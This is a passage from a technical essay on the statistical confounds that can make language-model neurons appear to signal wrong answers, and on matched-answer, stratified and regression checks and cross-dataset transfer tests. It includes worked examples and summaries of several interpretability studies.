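Wrong answers also tend to be longer. *The Illusion of Progress* used the length of a single answer as an error detector and got AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.73 on three data sets with two models. Eigenscore, a more elaborate detector, did only slightly better on average in one model and no better in the other, and its scores correlated with length at 0.83 and 0.89. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) found that, where responses varied widely in length, one model's hallucination rate rose from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest. This may be partly because a longer response contains more claims, any of which could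 be false.

The effect of response length on a neuron's score depends on how the researcher reduces its activations to one number. Suppose the researcher records whether a neuron was ever active in a response, and that a neuron unrelated to errors has a 1% chance of being active at each token. It will be active at least once in 18% of 20-token responses and 45% of 60-token ones, so the neuron will look error-selective if wrong responses are longer. The highest activation in a response also tends to rise with length. An average doesn't, but it still changes with length if the neuron tends to be active at the beginning or end of a response. Measuring only the answer tokens avoids most of these effects.

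In *Do LLMs Signal When They're Right?*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied long reasoning by having Qwen3-4B-Think, a small reasoning model, answer each problem from AIME 2024, a difficult maths competition, 64 times. For each response, they counted the distinct neurons that were active at any point, treating a neuron as active if its estimated contribution to the token the model produced was above a threshold. Wrong responses activated substantially more neurons than right ones.

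Researchers compared the number of distinct neurons active in right and wrong responses. Longer responses would be expected to activate more neurons, so they also compared the counts after equal numbers of tokens. Right responses still had fewer active neurons, so length alone can't explain the difference. They suggest that failing responses keep changing strategy and so use more of the network. If so, a neuron that responds to "let me try another approach" would be more active on wrong answers, even though the same phrase can come just before a successful correction.

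Matching the number of tokens doesn't control for difficulty, since hard problems could cause both wandering and errors. A better test is to choose among the 64 responses to the same problem, which keeps difficulty constant. Picking the response with the fewest active neurons gave 85.0% accuracy on the 60 problems from AIME 2024 and 2025, compared with 74.6% for an average response. So the count contains some information about the attempt itself, at least in competition maths. On graduate-level science questions the gain was only 0.4 percentage points, and on all three programming tests the rule did worse than an average response.

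If wrong responses activate more of the network in general, thousands of neurons will be slightly more active on them, and all could pass a significance test in a large study. Their shared cause might have little to do with any individual neuron.

Timing can be a confound even when the question is the same. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studied models that reuse the same layers several times for each token. Its classifier used the model's internal states from the opening of each response, before any answer was stated, and scored the right response above the wrong one in 74% of pairs from the same question. In most pairs, however, the wrong response stated its answer sooner. The classifier was right in 76% of those pairs and only 52% of the others. A simple classifier that used the words of the same opening did about as well, so the internal signal may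 mostly indicate that the model will answer early.

### Wording, answer type and option letters

A neuron can also respond to a particular word that happens to be more common in wrong answers. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, measured how strongly feed-forward neurons respond to the form of a word rather than its meaning. They used 407 English words with several meanings and nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters. Their factorial design compares pairs of sentences in four conditions:

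| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **Same word** | "bank" (finance) in both | "bank" (finance) and "bank" (river) |
| **Different word** | two synonyms | two unrelated words |

In all nine models, two senses of the same word, such as "bank", produced more similar activations than synonyms did, which suggests that neurons don't respond mainly to meaning. In LLaMA 2 70B, for instance, the average similarity was 0.117 for the same word with different meanings and 0.076 for synonyms. Ait Hou and Hwa also picked out neurons in GPT-2 that responded reliably to one word. About two-thirds of these responded almost equally to both of the word's meanings, and only 0.1% clearly distinguished them.

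A neuron that responds to particular wording can rank highly because that wording is more common in wrong answers. The feature for "the keys" that topped Moghadasi and Ghaderi's ranking in GPT-2 was an example. When activations are measured at the answer tokens, the wording is often the answer itself. Suppose a model tends to say "Shakespeare" when it can't identify an author, and does so in 50 of 1,000 wrong answers but only 5 of 1,000 right ones. A neuron that is active only on "Shakespeare" would have an AUROC of just 0.52, but a tie-corrected *z* of about 6, enough to pass Bonferroni's correction.

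Neurons that respond to "yes" and "no" can also look as if they respond to correctness, because a model's guess is often right on a yes-or-no question but almost never right when the answer is a name or date. When Seo and colleagues removed the two-choice questions from HotpotQA, the AUROC of their question-only classifier fell from about 0.7 to 0.55.

On multiple-choice tests, the option letter can also make a neuron look error-selective. Imagine a model taking a test of 2,000 questions with four options each. The model answers 1,000 of them correctly and picks A for all the others, and the correct letters are evenly distributed in both groups. It gets 250 of the others right, so it has 1,250 right answers, of which 500 are A, and 750 wrong answers, all of which are A. A neuron that is active only when the answer is A would have an AUROC of 0.80. Real models rarely favor one letter this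 strongly, but a much weaker preference would still produce a significant result.

### Confidence

Models tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so a neuron that helps set confidence can correlate with errors without representing them. The clearest examples are the "entropy neurons" that Stolfo, Wu and colleagues describe in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*. They found these neurons in the final layer of several models, from GPT-2 to LLaMA 2 7B. Entropy here measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, so high entropy means low confidence.

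To choose a token, the model first rescales its final residual stream, a step called layer normalisation. It then multiplies the result by an "unembedding" matrix to get a score, or logit, for each possible token, and converts the logits into probabilities. An entropy neuron has a long output vector, but the unembedding matrix maps that vector's direction almost to zero, so the neuron favours no particular token. The vector makes the residual stream longer, so layer normalisation shrinks everything else in the stream, which moves all the logits closer together.

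Suppose three possible tokens have logits of 4, 2 and 0. Their probabilities are 87%, 12% and 2%. If an entropy neuron halves the logits to 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities become 67%, 24% and 9%. The model is much less confident, but the most likely token is the same.

Stolfo and colleagues tested this mechanism by replacing a neuron's activation with its average value. Holding the normalisation scale fixed removed much of the effect on the model's predictions for entropy neurons, but made no significant difference for randomly chosen neurons. They also found that one of the strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 slightly worsened correct predictions but prevented very large losses when the model would otherwise have been confidently wrong, which they describe as hedging.

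An entropy neuron that lowers the model's confidence where mistakes are likely would be more active on wrong answers. It may respond only to contexts where predictions often fail, without containing any information about whether the chosen answer is false. But in repeated text, where GPT-2 can predict the next token with high confidence, one such neuron also became more active and reduced that confidence. Entropy neurons could therefore appear at either end of a ranking.

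Some of the usual scoring methods would also favor entropy neurons. CETT and the scaled difference in means both multiply by the length of a neuron's output vector, and entropy neurons have unusually long output vectors. The best-known H-neurons in Gemma 3 4B are too early in the model to be entropy neurons, in layers 16 and 20 of 34, but they could still respond to confidence in some other way. The active-neuron count in *Do LLMs Signal When They're Right?* was also higher when entropy was higher, so its link with errors may partly reflect low confidence.

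Confidence also overlaps with the other confounds. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) tested the logit gap, a measure of token-level certainty. The logit gap ranked a right answer above a wrong one 80.1% of the time when the answers were to different questions, but only 58.3% of the time when they were to the same question. About 99% of the pairs were from different questions, so the pooled AUROC of 0.799 almost entirely reflects the stronger result. Much of the logit gap's ability to separate right answers from wrong ones evidently comes from differences in question difficulty.

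The overlap with length seems smaller. In *The First Token Knows* (2026), confidence at the start of an answer correlated only weakly with the answer's length (−0.11 to −0.25). On one of two data sets, the correlation fell almost to zero after adjusting for correctness.

### Are difficulty and confidence really confounds?

Whether these factors are a problem depends on what the researcher wants to claim. Difficulty and confidence are useful signals for an error detector. But a detector that uses neurons should do better than simpler ones that use the question text, the answer's length or the token probabilities, since otherwise there is no reason to measure neurons. A detector that responds only to difficulty also can't choose the best of several answers to one question, and the medical neuron from the beginning of this section would be useless in a hospital, where every question is medical.

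A neuron that seems to respond to a model's mistakes may instead respond to hard questions. These two explanations predict the same results on filtered data, but different results when the model gets the same question right on one try and wrong on another. A researcher could make the more modest claim that the neuron represents the model's chance of answering a question correctly. Difficulty for that model would then be what the claim is about, not a confound, but the researcher would still need to rule out topic, length and wording.

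Confidence is the hardest of these factors to adjust for, because a model that represented its own mistakes would probably also become less confident when it made them. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) borrows a distinction from neuroscience. In a "first-order" account, confidence depends only on the signals that produced the answer, such as the token probabilities, while in a "second-order" account it also depends on separate signals about whether the answer is right. If the first-order account is correct, a neuron that follows confidence adds little information beyond the token probabilities. But adjusting for confidence could remove part of the signal the researcher is looking for if the second-order account is correct. A neuron that loses its association with errors after this adjustment may therefore still be error-selective.

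Answers where confidence does not match correctness are the most informative. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) points out that models can produce false statements with low entropy, and that a trained refusal such as "I don't know" can have entropy as low as a confident correct answer. For questions about citations, the usual relation between entropy and truth reversed. A neuron that only follows confidence should have similar activations on confident false answers and confident true ones. If a neuron's activations differ between those two groups, and the questions are equally hard, that is much better evidence that it responds to the error.

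## Comparing like with like: matched answers and statistical adjustment

When a model gets a question right on some tries and wrong on others, the topic, wording and difficulty are the same for both kinds of answer. A neuron that responds only to those properties can't separate the right answers from the wrong ones. This comparison needs such questions, but the ten-out-of-ten filter of Gao and colleagues discards them. In the Gemma replication, it removed 385 of 3,500 questions.

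### Right and wrong answers to the same question

1. Sample each question at least ten times, label every answer and drop the refusals.
2. Keep the questions that have at least one right and one wrong answer.
3. Measure each neuron at the answer tokens. (At the last prompt token, its activation is identical for every answer to the question.)
4. Compute the neuron's AUROC separately for each question.
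5. Average these AUROCs over the questions.
6. Shuffle the labels within each question, with the same shuffle for all neurons, and record the highest average. Repeat this 999 times.

Here is one neuron measured on ten answers to each of three questions:

| Question | Activations on right answers | Activations on wrong answers | Pairs with the wrong answer higher | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.3, 0.7 | 12 of 16 | 0.75 |
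| Middling | 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 | 0.9, 1.3, 1.5, 1.7, 1.8 | 17 of 25 | 0.68 |
| Hard | 2.1, 2.5 | 1.9, 2.0, 2.2, 2.3, 2.4, 2.6, 2.7, 2.8 | 9 of 16 | 0.56 |

The average within-question AUROC is 0.66. Pooling all 30 answers raises it to 0.81 because the neuron is also more active on harder questions, where most of the wrong answers are. A neuron whose activation was 1, 2 and 3 on the three questions, regardless of the answer, would have a pooled AUROC of 0.77 and a within-question AUROC of 0.50. Three questions are far too few to judge the 0.66, since roughly one within-question shuffle in ten would give an AUROC at least as high.

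There are two ways to average. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* gives every question equal weight, while *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) gives every pair of answers equal weight:

$$A_{\text{within}} = \frac{\sum_q n_{1q}\, n_{0q}\, A_q}{\sum_q n_{1q}\, n_{0q}}$$

Here $n_{1q}$ and $n_{0q}$ are the numbers of wrong and right answers to question *q*, and $A_q$ is its AUROC. If every question has the same number of answers, weighting by pairs gives the smallest standard error for a neuron that doesn't separate wrong answers from right ones. It also gives more weight to questions with a more even split. With ten answers, an even split gives 25 pairs and a nine-to-one split gives 9.

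Duplicates are a problem when answers are short. Suppose the model writes just "Paris" six times and "Lyon" four times in answer to a question. Every "Paris" gives the same activation, and so does every "Lyon", so the ten answers contain only two distinct measurements, and shuffling their labels individually would overstate the evidence. The simplest remedy is to take one right and one wrong answer from each question. The neuron's score is then the share of questions on which the wrong answer has the higher activation, and each shuffle uses a coin flip per question to decide whether to swap the two labels. With 1,000 questions, the standard error is 0.016 and the Bonferroni cutoff over 348,160 neurons is about 0.583, slightly stricter than the 0.568 for unmatched answers.

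The difficulty is finding questions that a model answers both rightly and wrongly across samples. If 11% of questions qualify, as in the Gemma replication, a researcher needs about 9,000 questions and 90,000 answers to get 1,000 matched pairs. Drawing more answers per question helps only up to a point. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) drew 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 factual questions from three models. All 1,000 answers were wrong for 56% of the questions and right for about 8%.

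Gekhman and colleagues kept the all-wrong questions by adding the reference answer themselves. This is risky for a neuron ranking, because the model almost never writes that answer. A neuron that responds to surprising text would separate the reference answer from the model's own wrong answers.

### What the same question doesn't control

Even among attempts at the same question, wrong answers can be longer than right ones, sometimes because of how the researcher labels them. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, 60.6% of answers to school maths problems counted as correct when the model had 224 tokens to answer. With 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers that stated a readable result were correct. Many of the answers marked wrong at 224 tokens had reached the limit before they were finished, so a neuron that responds to long-winded reasoning would have separated them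 from the right answers even within one question.

Chen and colleagues choose the response with the fewest active neurons. This rule may also partly favor short responses, so choosing the shortest response would be a useful baseline. On the competition problems, their rule was 1.7 percentage points less accurate than a majority vote among the 64 answers.

The wrong answer is another confound. If the model's only wrong answer to a question is "Lyon", a neuron that responds to Lyon gets an AUROC of 1 on that question. This effect mostly averages out over many questions, unless the wrong answers have something in common. A model that guesses when it is unsure may tend to name famous people and places, and a neuron that responds to famous names would then score well across questions. Researchers can check for this by holding the answer fixed and varying the question, comparing "Shakespeare" where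 it is right with "Shakespeare" where it is wrong. A neuron that passes both comparisons can't be responding only to the question or only to the answer.

A neuron may also be more active when the sampled answer was unlikely. On questions the model usually gets right, wrong answers are unlikely, so this neuron will be more active on them. On questions where the model usually gives one particular wrong answer, the right answer is unlikely, so the neuron's AUROC should fall below 0.5. Reporting AUROC separately for the two kinds of question would reveal this reversal, which a single average could hide.

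Finally, the method favours questions of middling difficulty. With ten samples, a question the model gets right 99% of the time has less than a 10% chance of producing both right and wrong answers. Mistakes the model makes every time never enter the comparison. These may be the ones a user most needs to catch, and they could involve different neurons.

### What same-question tests have found

Orgad and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in 2024. They sampled 30 answers to each question and let their probe, which they had trained in the ordinary way to detect errors, choose one. These are the accuracies on TriviaQA:

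| Model | Random choice | Most common answer | Probe's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 54% | 65% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 64% | 67% | 71% |
| Llama 3 8B | 58% | 68% | 68% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 67% | 71% | 73% |

The probe beat a random choice in all four models, so it carried information about which answer was right. But for the two models without instruction training, it did no better than picking the most common answer. Part of its advantage may come from avoiding refusals. On questions that Mistral Instruct refused at least half the time, accuracy rose from 6% with a random choice to 28% with the probe, but choosing any real answer over a refusal would also raise accuracy on those questions.

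The best evidence comes from questions on which Mistral Instruct gave the same wrong answer at least half the time but was right at least once. On these questions, a random choice was right 15% of the time and the probe was right 53% of the time. For example, when asked which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000, the model answered "Caerleon" 29 times and "Blaenavon", the correct answer, once. The probe picked Blaenavon, whereas a probe that only measured how likely the model was to give each answer would have picked Caerleon.

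Gekhman and colleagues measured, for each question, the share of right–wrong answer pairs that a score puts in the correct order. They pointed out that ordinary training data consists mostly of right answers to questions the model knows and wrong answers to questions it doesn't. A probe trained on such data may therefore learn to detect whether the model knows the answer rather than whether a particular answer is right. They didn't test whether this happens, but they avoided the risk by training on one right and one wrong answer to each question. The same reasoning supports using matched answers to build a neuron ranking as well as to check one.

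Their probe ordered more pairs correctly than any of three scores based on token probabilities, in all 12 combinations of model and question type. The average relative gap was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. One weakness is that each right training answer was the model's top choice, while the wrong one was sampled at a high temperature, which makes unlikely words more common. A probe could partly separate those pairs by likelihood, but that can't explain the whole result, because the probe beat likelihood on the test questions.

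Confidence scores are much worse at separating right from wrong answers to the same question than their reputation suggests. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* compared several scores, using 30 answers per question. A high-or-low confidence rating from the model was the best calibrated, meaning that it matched the model's accuracy most closely, but it ranked the right answer above the wrong one in only 52.2% of same-question pairs. The score that ranked answers best was the probability the model gives to "true" when asked whether its answer is correct, which put the right answer higher in 62.3% of pairs.

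In four of the five models in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, certainty at the answer tokens separated right from wrong answers to the same question better than certainty averaged over the reasoning did. Information about the question's difficulty was already available early in the response, so an early measurement is more likely to pick out neurons that track it.

Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, tested models that write computer code by repeatedly revising a partly hidden draft. They compared programs that passed the tests with programs that failed them on the same problem. For one model, DiffuCoder, a probe had a within-problem AUROC of 0.842, but the model's token entropy reached 0.838. Only 19 of the 120 problems had both passing and failing programs, so the small difference between the two scores means little.

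They also acknowledge several flaws in their statistics. One is that they shuffled the labels without refitting the probe, which understates how well a probe could do by chance. This flaw wouldn't affect a ranking by individual AUROC, because there is no probe to refit.

These studies give good reason to think that a same-question signal often exists, though Bulut's reconstruction shows that it sometimes doesn't. They don't show that any individual neuron carries the signal, because they tested whole vectors, token probabilities or counts of active neurons.

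### Matched options and the Truth Neurons study

Another way to hold the question fixed is to show the model a right and a wrong answer and ask it to choose. *Truth Neurons* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) did this with TruthfulQA, a set of 790 questions that target common misconceptions. Each prompt listed one right and one wrong option as A and B in random order, and the two were similar in length and format where possible.

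The matching was needed because, in an older multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, a simple set of rules that ignored the question could pick the right option 79.6% of the time. Anyone who builds matched options should run a similar check by training a classifier on the options alone. If the classifier beats guessing, the right and wrong options still differ in some superficial way.

Both options are in the same prompt, so a neuron has only one activation and there is nothing to compare between right and wrong. Li and colleagues scored each neuron's *contribution* instead, using a method called integrated gradients:

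$$\mathrm{Attr} = (z - z_0) \times \text{average of } \frac{\partial P}{\partial z} \text{ between } z_0 \text{ and } z$$

Here *z* is the neuron's activation, $z_0$ is its activation on a baseline input, and *P* is the probability of a given letter. They averaged the gradient over 20 steps. A neuron's score is its attribution for the right letter minus its attribution for the wrong one. If an activation rises from 0 to 2, and the average gradient is 0.03 for the right letter and −0.02 for the wrong one, the attributions are 0.06 and −0.04, and the score is 0.10.

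They chose candidates on half of the data, keeping neurons whose scores were among the largest on at least 40% of the questions. They then tested these on the other half with a Bonferroni correction. Their "neurons" include units in the attention layers as well as feed-forward neurons. Finally, they set the selected neurons to zero and measured accuracy on TruthfulQA, where guessing gets 50%:

| Model | Neurons | Unchanged | Random neurons set to zero | Truth neurons set to zero |
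|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 35 | 65.7% | 65.9% | 58.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 114 | 55.6% | 55.5% | 49.9% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 655 | 50.8% | 51.4% | 49.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37 | 62.2% | 62.1% | 43.3% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 181 | 58.1% | 58.5% | 50.0% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 75 | 61.9% | 61.9% | 49.4% |

Accuracy also fell in all six models on a two-option version of TriviaQA, by 0.6 to 11.3 percentage points. So a few dozen neurons can matter a great deal for this task, and random neurons don't have the same effect.

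It is less clear that the neurons represent truth. Accuracy fell to about 50% for most of the models, as we would also expect if they could no longer compare two options or connect an option with its letter. Li and colleagues also adjusted one selection threshold by hand for each model, until the drop was noticeable and the model could still follow instructions. The drop is therefore partly a result of how they selected the neurons, and they did no such tuning for the random neurons.

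The study also kept only questions that the model answered correctly, which can undo the balance created by random ordering. A model biased towards A might get 320 of 400 questions right when the right option is A, but only 200 of 400 when it is B. A would then be the right option in 62% of the 520 questions kept. A neuron that only pushes the model towards A, scoring 1 when A is right and −1 when B is right, would average 0.23 instead of zero. Showing every question in both orders, and keeping it only if the model is right both times, would fix this.

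The same filter leaves no mistakes in the data. The method finds neurons that help a model choose correctly between given answers, which is different from finding neurons that are more active when the model writes a wrong answer of its own.

Researchers can also run the model on each matched answer separately, which gives each one its own activation. Miglani and colleagues made tiny changes to programs, such as replacing "<" with "<=", and matched passing and failing versions by the kind of change. Their probe separated the two with AUROCs of 0.67 and 0.69 on two sets of problems. Both are lower than the 0.842 on programs that DiffuCoder wrote itself, but differences in length or style can hardly explain the separation.

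### Stratified AUROC

If each question has only one answer, a researcher can still compare answers that are alike in measurable properties. The researcher groups the answers into strata by subject, difficulty and length, then computes the AUROC within each stratum. The formula for weighting by pairs still applies, with strata in place of questions, and the shuffles stay within strata. The AUROC of the earlier neuron that responds to medical language would fall from 0.63 to 0.50 once trivia and medicine were in separate strata.

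Stratifying assumes that right and wrong answers in the same stratum don't differ in anything else that affects the neuron. A stratum with only right or only wrong answers adds nothing to the comparison, and small strata are more likely to have this problem. In the running example, five subjects, five difficulty bands and three length bands make 75 strata, with an average of 27 answers each. If difficulty means the model's own success rate, stratifying is impossible, because every question that passes the ten-out-of-ten filter has a success rate of 0 or 1, so no stratum contains both right and wrong answers.

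*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) used this approach on questions whose accuracy varied from 19.5% to 62.2% by category. A probe on the model's internal states predicted correctness 2.4 percentage points better than the best predictor that used only the prompt. Within two of the categories, the differences were +3.0 and −2.5 points, both consistent with zero. The same approach did find a signal distinguishing refusals from made-up answers, where the probe's advantage was 7.4 points overall and 9.6 within the category that contained all the refusals. This makes the lack of a result for correctness more informative, though the study could still have missed a small effect.

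### Regression

Regression adjusts for several properties at once without dividing the data into small groups. For each neuron, the researcher fits

$$a_i = \alpha_{s(i)} + \beta\, w_i + \gamma_1 d_i + \gamma_2 \ell_i + \gamma_3 c_i + \varepsilon_i$$

where $a_i$ is the activation on answer *i*, $w_i$ is 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, and $d_i$, $\ell_i$ and $c_i$ are its difficulty, length and confidence. Each subject has its own constant $\alpha_s$, and $\varepsilon_i$ is whatever remains. The coefficient β is the difference between wrong and right answers after adjustment. All neurons share the same right-hand side, so fitting 348,160 regressions takes little more work than fitting one.

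The regression relies on a stronger assumption, that activation changes linearly with each property and with the same slope for every subject. Where right and wrong answers hardly overlap in a property, as with easy and hard questions after filtering, β depends almost entirely on that assumption. Giving every *question* its own constant avoids most of this problem and turns the regression into another same-question comparison.

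A related test is whether internal measurements improve a prediction that already uses the simple properties. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, adding hidden states to a baseline of length and token confidence raised the AUROC by 0.111 on 680 logic questions and by 0.095 on 599 new ones. When the baseline also included proof depth and prompt length, the first gain was still 0.106, but the second fell to 0.032 (95% interval −0.031 to 0.098). Both sets of questions came from the same generator, yet their adjusted gains differed, so a single adjusted result deserves caution.

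### How adjustment goes wrong

Coarse bands leave much of a confound in place. The earlier idealised neuron, whose activation equals the question's chance of a wrong answer, has a pooled AUROC of 0.83 and a within-question AUROC of 0.50. With *k* equal difficulty bands, its stratified AUROC is

$$0.5 + \frac{1}{2k + 1/k}$$

which is 0.72 with two bands, 0.60 with five and 0.55 with ten. With 2,000 answers, five bands would still leave this neuron above Bonferroni's cutoff.

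Measuring difficulty badly has a similar effect. If the researcher estimates each question's difficulty from three other answers and adjusts for it by regression, the difference between the same neuron's average activations on wrong and right answers falls only from 0.33 to 0.17. With ten other answers, it is still 0.08. The estimate must exclude the answer being scored, because that answer's label would otherwise be used both to estimate difficulty and to group the answer as wrong or right.

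Adjusting for a *consequence* of the error can remove a real signal. Suppose a neuron's activation is one standard deviation higher on wrong answers, and this activity makes the response longer, perhaps by starting a round of checking. If the activity accounts for half the variation in length within each group, adjusting for length halves the difference to 0.5 standard deviations. The difference would also shrink for a neuron that only responded to length, so a smaller β doesn't distinguish the two cases.

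Adjusting for length can even create a false difference. Suppose a topic neuron has the same average activation on right and wrong answers, but responses tend to be longer when they are on its topic and when they contain errors. Among responses of equal length, the wrong ones will tend to be on other topics, since the error already accounts for their length, so the neuron will look more active on right answers. With effects as large as those in the previous example, the false difference would be half a standard deviation.

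The number of tokens before the answer is safer to adjust for than the length of the whole response, because a neuron's activation at the answer tokens can't affect the text before them. An earlier mistake could still have lengthened that text, so researchers should report each neuron's score before adjustment and after each adjustment separately. This also shows which property accounted for any change in the score.

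| Suspected confound | Check | Result if the neuron is confounded |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | AUROC within each subject | Close to 0.5 in every subject |
| Difficulty | AUROC within questions that have right and wrong answers | Close to 0.5 |
| Length | AUROC among answers with similar numbers of tokens before the answer | Close to 0.5 |
| The answer's wording | Same answer, right for one question and wrong for another | Close to 0.5 |
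| Option letter | Same options in both orders | The score changes sign when the order changes |
| Likelihood of the answer | Within-question AUROC, separately for questions usually right and usually wrong | On opposite sides of 0.5 |

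## Testing the ranking on new questions and new subjects

A neuron can pass all of these checks on trivia questions and still have no relation to errors in law or medicine. Researchers test how far a ranking extends in three ways:

- **New questions from the same dataset.** The earlier split-half test does this. It removes luck in the selection, but not a confound that runs through the whole dataset.
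- **Another dataset.** The researcher trains a classifier on one dataset and applies it, unchanged, to another. If it still predicts errors, it transfers.
- **A fresh ranking.** The researcher ranks all the neurons again on the other dataset and compares the two lists.

A classifier trained on one subject can work on another even if the lists of neurons selected for the two subjects differ. Suppose two neurons have almost identical activations, and a sparse probe selects one of them on trivia and the other on medicine. The trivia classifier still works on medical questions because its neuron is just as informative there. Transfer can also fail when the lists match, for example if a neuron is more active on wrong answers in trivia but more active on right answers in medicine.

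### From trivia to other factual questions

Gao and colleagues trained their classifiers on TriviaQA and applied them to NQ-Open (web searches), BioASQ (biomedicine) and a set of questions about invented things, such as who makes the medicine "volor pri octacap". As on TriviaQA, guessing would be right 50% of the time. Here are the accuracies, with those of equally many random neurons in brackets:

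| Model | NQ-Open | BioASQ | Invented things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 71.5% (56.1%) | 75.5% (59.4%) | 91.1% (80.9%) |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 71.3% (56.8%) | 69.5% (52.8%) | 86.6% (57.4%) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.7% (59.7%) | 71.0% (56.0%) | 71.9% (56.9%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.6% (58.5%) | 72.0% (61.8%) | 95.9% (58.2%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.3% (53.0%) | 66.0% (52.9%) | 43.1% (50.6%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 67.2% (58.9%) | 74.3% (66.9%) | 96.7% (69.6%) |

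On NQ-Open and BioASQ, classifiers using the H-neurons were more accurate than those using random neurons in all twelve cases, by 7 to 17 percentage points. Their average accuracy was 79% on TriviaQA, 69% on NQ-Open and 71% on BioASQ, so they kept about two-thirds to three-quarters of their advantage over guessing on the two new datasets. This is good evidence that the classifiers learned more than the quirks of TriviaQA.

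The results on invented things are harder to interpret. The honest reply to a question about "volor pri octacap" is that the model doesn't know of it, so the "right" answers must be mostly refusals or corrections. The classifier therefore has to separate made-up answers from refusals, which were absent from its training data and differ from made-up answers in obvious ways. In Mistral 7B, even a classifier using random neurons scored 80.9%. A score of 96.7% on this test is impressive for detecting fabrication, but it is weak evidence that the classifier can tell a false answer from a true one.

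Llama 3.1 8B did worse than guessing, with an accuracy of 43.1%. Its classifier flagged honest replies about 14 percentage points more often than fabrications. A badly placed threshold alone can't explain this, because flagging every reply or none gives 50%. Gao and colleagues overlook this case when they write that H-neurons beat random ones across all models and settings. The classifier used only about nine neurons and its training data contained no refusals, so there was little to determine how it would score one.

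Cavus and colleagues tested transfer in every direction between three datasets, using Gemma 3 4B. These are the AUROCs:

| Trained on | Tested on TriviaQA | Tested on BioASQ | Tested on NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.811 | 0.868 | 0.721 |
| BioASQ | 0.626 | 0.969 | 0.646 |
| NQ-Open | 0.684 | 0.809 | 0.702 |

All six transfers scored above 0.5, from 0.626 to 0.868. A transfer score should be compared with the score of a classifier trained on the target dataset, because some datasets are easier than others. The TriviaQA classifier did better on BioASQ than on TriviaQA, but right and wrong answers are easier to separate on BioASQ, where a classifier trained on that dataset scored 0.969. By the same comparison, nothing was lost in the transfer from TriviaQA to NQ-Open (0.721 against 0.702). However, Cavus and colleagues counted refusals as wrong, so a neuron that responds to refusals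 could separate wrong answers from right ones on all three datasets.

A classifier can also rank answers from a new dataset better than chance but fail to classify them. The BioASQ classifier had an AUROC of 0.646 on NQ-Open, but its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on right and wrong answers) was 0.500, no better than guessing. It still tended to give wrong answers higher scores than right ones, but its threshold was wrong for the new dataset. Anyone who uses such a detector on new material needs some labelled answers from that material to reset the threshold.

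### From one subject to a very different one

Vaddi and Vaddi included subjects much less like trivia. They tested each of their sparse probes on all six subjects, in five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The last two columns give AUROCs averaged over the models.

| Subject | Task | Form of answer | Probe trained on this subject | Probes trained on the other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | Trivia | Free text | 0.861 | 0.536 |
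| Law | Identify a court's holding | Five options | 0.796 | 0.597 |
| Finance | Judge the sentiment of a phrase | Three classes | 0.811 | 0.568 |
| Science | School science questions | Four options | 0.802 | 0.590 |
| Morality | Judge an action | Two classes | 0.846 | 0.574 |
| Code | Find a vulnerability | Two classes | 0.585 | 0.515 |

The overall average was 0.783 within a subject and 0.563 across subjects. Code contributed little to the gap, since even the probes trained on it barely worked. Without code, the averages were 0.823 and 0.590, so the drop was just as large. The best transfers were between law and science, at 0.698 in one direction and 0.722 in the other.

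The individual figures are much less reliable than these averages. The test sets had between 26 and 264 answers, so if half the answers were wrong, the standard error of an AUROC is about 0.115 for the smallest set and 0.036 for the largest. The paper also gives two different AUROCs for the same within-subject cases, such as 0.890 and 0.662 for Llama 3.1 8B on finance. The two sets of figures have nearly the same average (0.783 and 0.793), so the main result doesn't depend on which set is right.

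Of the 150 transfers between subjects, 42 had an AUROC below 0.5, meaning the probe tended to score right answers higher than wrong ones. Most of these are compatible with chance, and only about ten were more than two standard errors below 0.5. The lowest of 150 useless probes would typically be about 2.6 standard errors below, so a few of the results are too low to dismiss. In Nemotron 4B, the probe trained on code scored 0.210 on only 66 moral judgments, about four standard errors below 0.5. In Phi-3.5, the probe trained on law scored 0.256 on 192 moral judgments, almost six standard errors below.

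### Why a classifier can do worse than chance

Vaddi and Vaddi offer three explanations for the poor transfer. Models may store knowledge of each subject in different neurons, and errors may occur when those neurons fail. Each subject may instead need its own kind of reasoning, which uses its own neurons. Or the model's confidence may be miscalibrated differently in each subject, and the probes may detect only this miscalibration. They prefer the first two explanations, partly because they take scores far below 0.5 as a sign that the subjects' error signals conflict.

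The model's choice of answer is a possible confound, which would produce the same results without any conflict between error signals. A neuron could be active only when the model answers "yes", whether or not that answer is right, both to "is this code vulnerable?" and to "is this action wrong?". If the model calls code vulnerable too often, so that "yes" makes up 80% of its wrong answers and 40% of its right ones, the neuron's AUROC on code is 0.5 + (0.8 − 0.4)/2, or 0.70. If the model calls actions wrong too rarely, so that "yes" makes up 20% of its wrong answers and 60% of its right ones, the same neuron's AUROC on morality is 0.30.

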